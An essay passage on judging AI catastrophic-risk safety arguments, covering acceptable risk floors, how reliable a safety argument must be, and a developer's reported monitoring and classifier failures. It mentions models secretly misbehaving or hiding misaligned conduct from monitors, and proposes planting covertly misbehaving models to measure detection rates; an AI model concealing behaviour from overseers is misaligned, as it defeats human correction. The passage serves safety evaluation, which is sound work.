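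Price's principle is easier to defend as a rule about attention. Under it, people shouldn't dismiss a risk that exceeds the limit, but they don't always have to stop because of it. He compares dismissive comments about AI with NASA's reaction the night before *Challenger*'s last flight, when engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised a delay because of the cold. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The 2023 *Nature* editorial called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present harms. Price replies that regulators need to handle both, but he grants that time and money are limited. Those limits matter for small floors, because a risk of one in a million has to compete for attention with many others of the same size.

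### What a safety argument would need

A developer who wants to claim a risk below some target has to show that

P(¬A) ≤ target / P(X|¬A)

Suppose a developer wants to show that the risk of catastrophe is at most one in a million. If the risk is 10% when its safety argument fails, the argument can have at most a one in 100,000 chance of being flawed. No kind of argument examined so far has been shown to be that reliable. If the risk were 0.1% when the argument fails, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw would be low enough. Developers should therefore put as much effort into showing that the risk would be low if the argument failed as into showing that the argument is sound. The best reasons to think the risk would be low are facts that hold even if the developer has completely misjudged its model, such as that the model lacks the skills to do lasting damage or has no access to anything dangerous.

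Extra arguments can also lower P(¬A), but much less if they tend to fail together. For example, many of the claims about misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's August 2026 report rely on the company not having seen any severe cases. That is good evidence only if the models can't hide such behaviour, so Anthropic also argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If that claim is wrong, several of the others fail too.

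The company's checks have also gone wrong in more ordinary ways. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it did not think they posed a significant danger with a model of that ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the later report, describes a gap in a safety classifier that the company failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic (2026) also corrected the summary of one model's documentation, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the main text gave it as "very low". That error was harmless, but the others suggest that the chance of a flaw in such a report is at least about one percent. The company deserves credit for letting outsiders know this.

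Outside reviewers help, and Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report alongside an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But reviewers miss most planted errors in ordinary papers, so a company would also need to measure how often its own process fails. It could train some models to misbehave secretly, mix them with normal ones, and count how many its safety team catches. If the team caught all 20 of 20 planted models, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 catches in a row, and the planted models would have to be as hard to catch as a real one.
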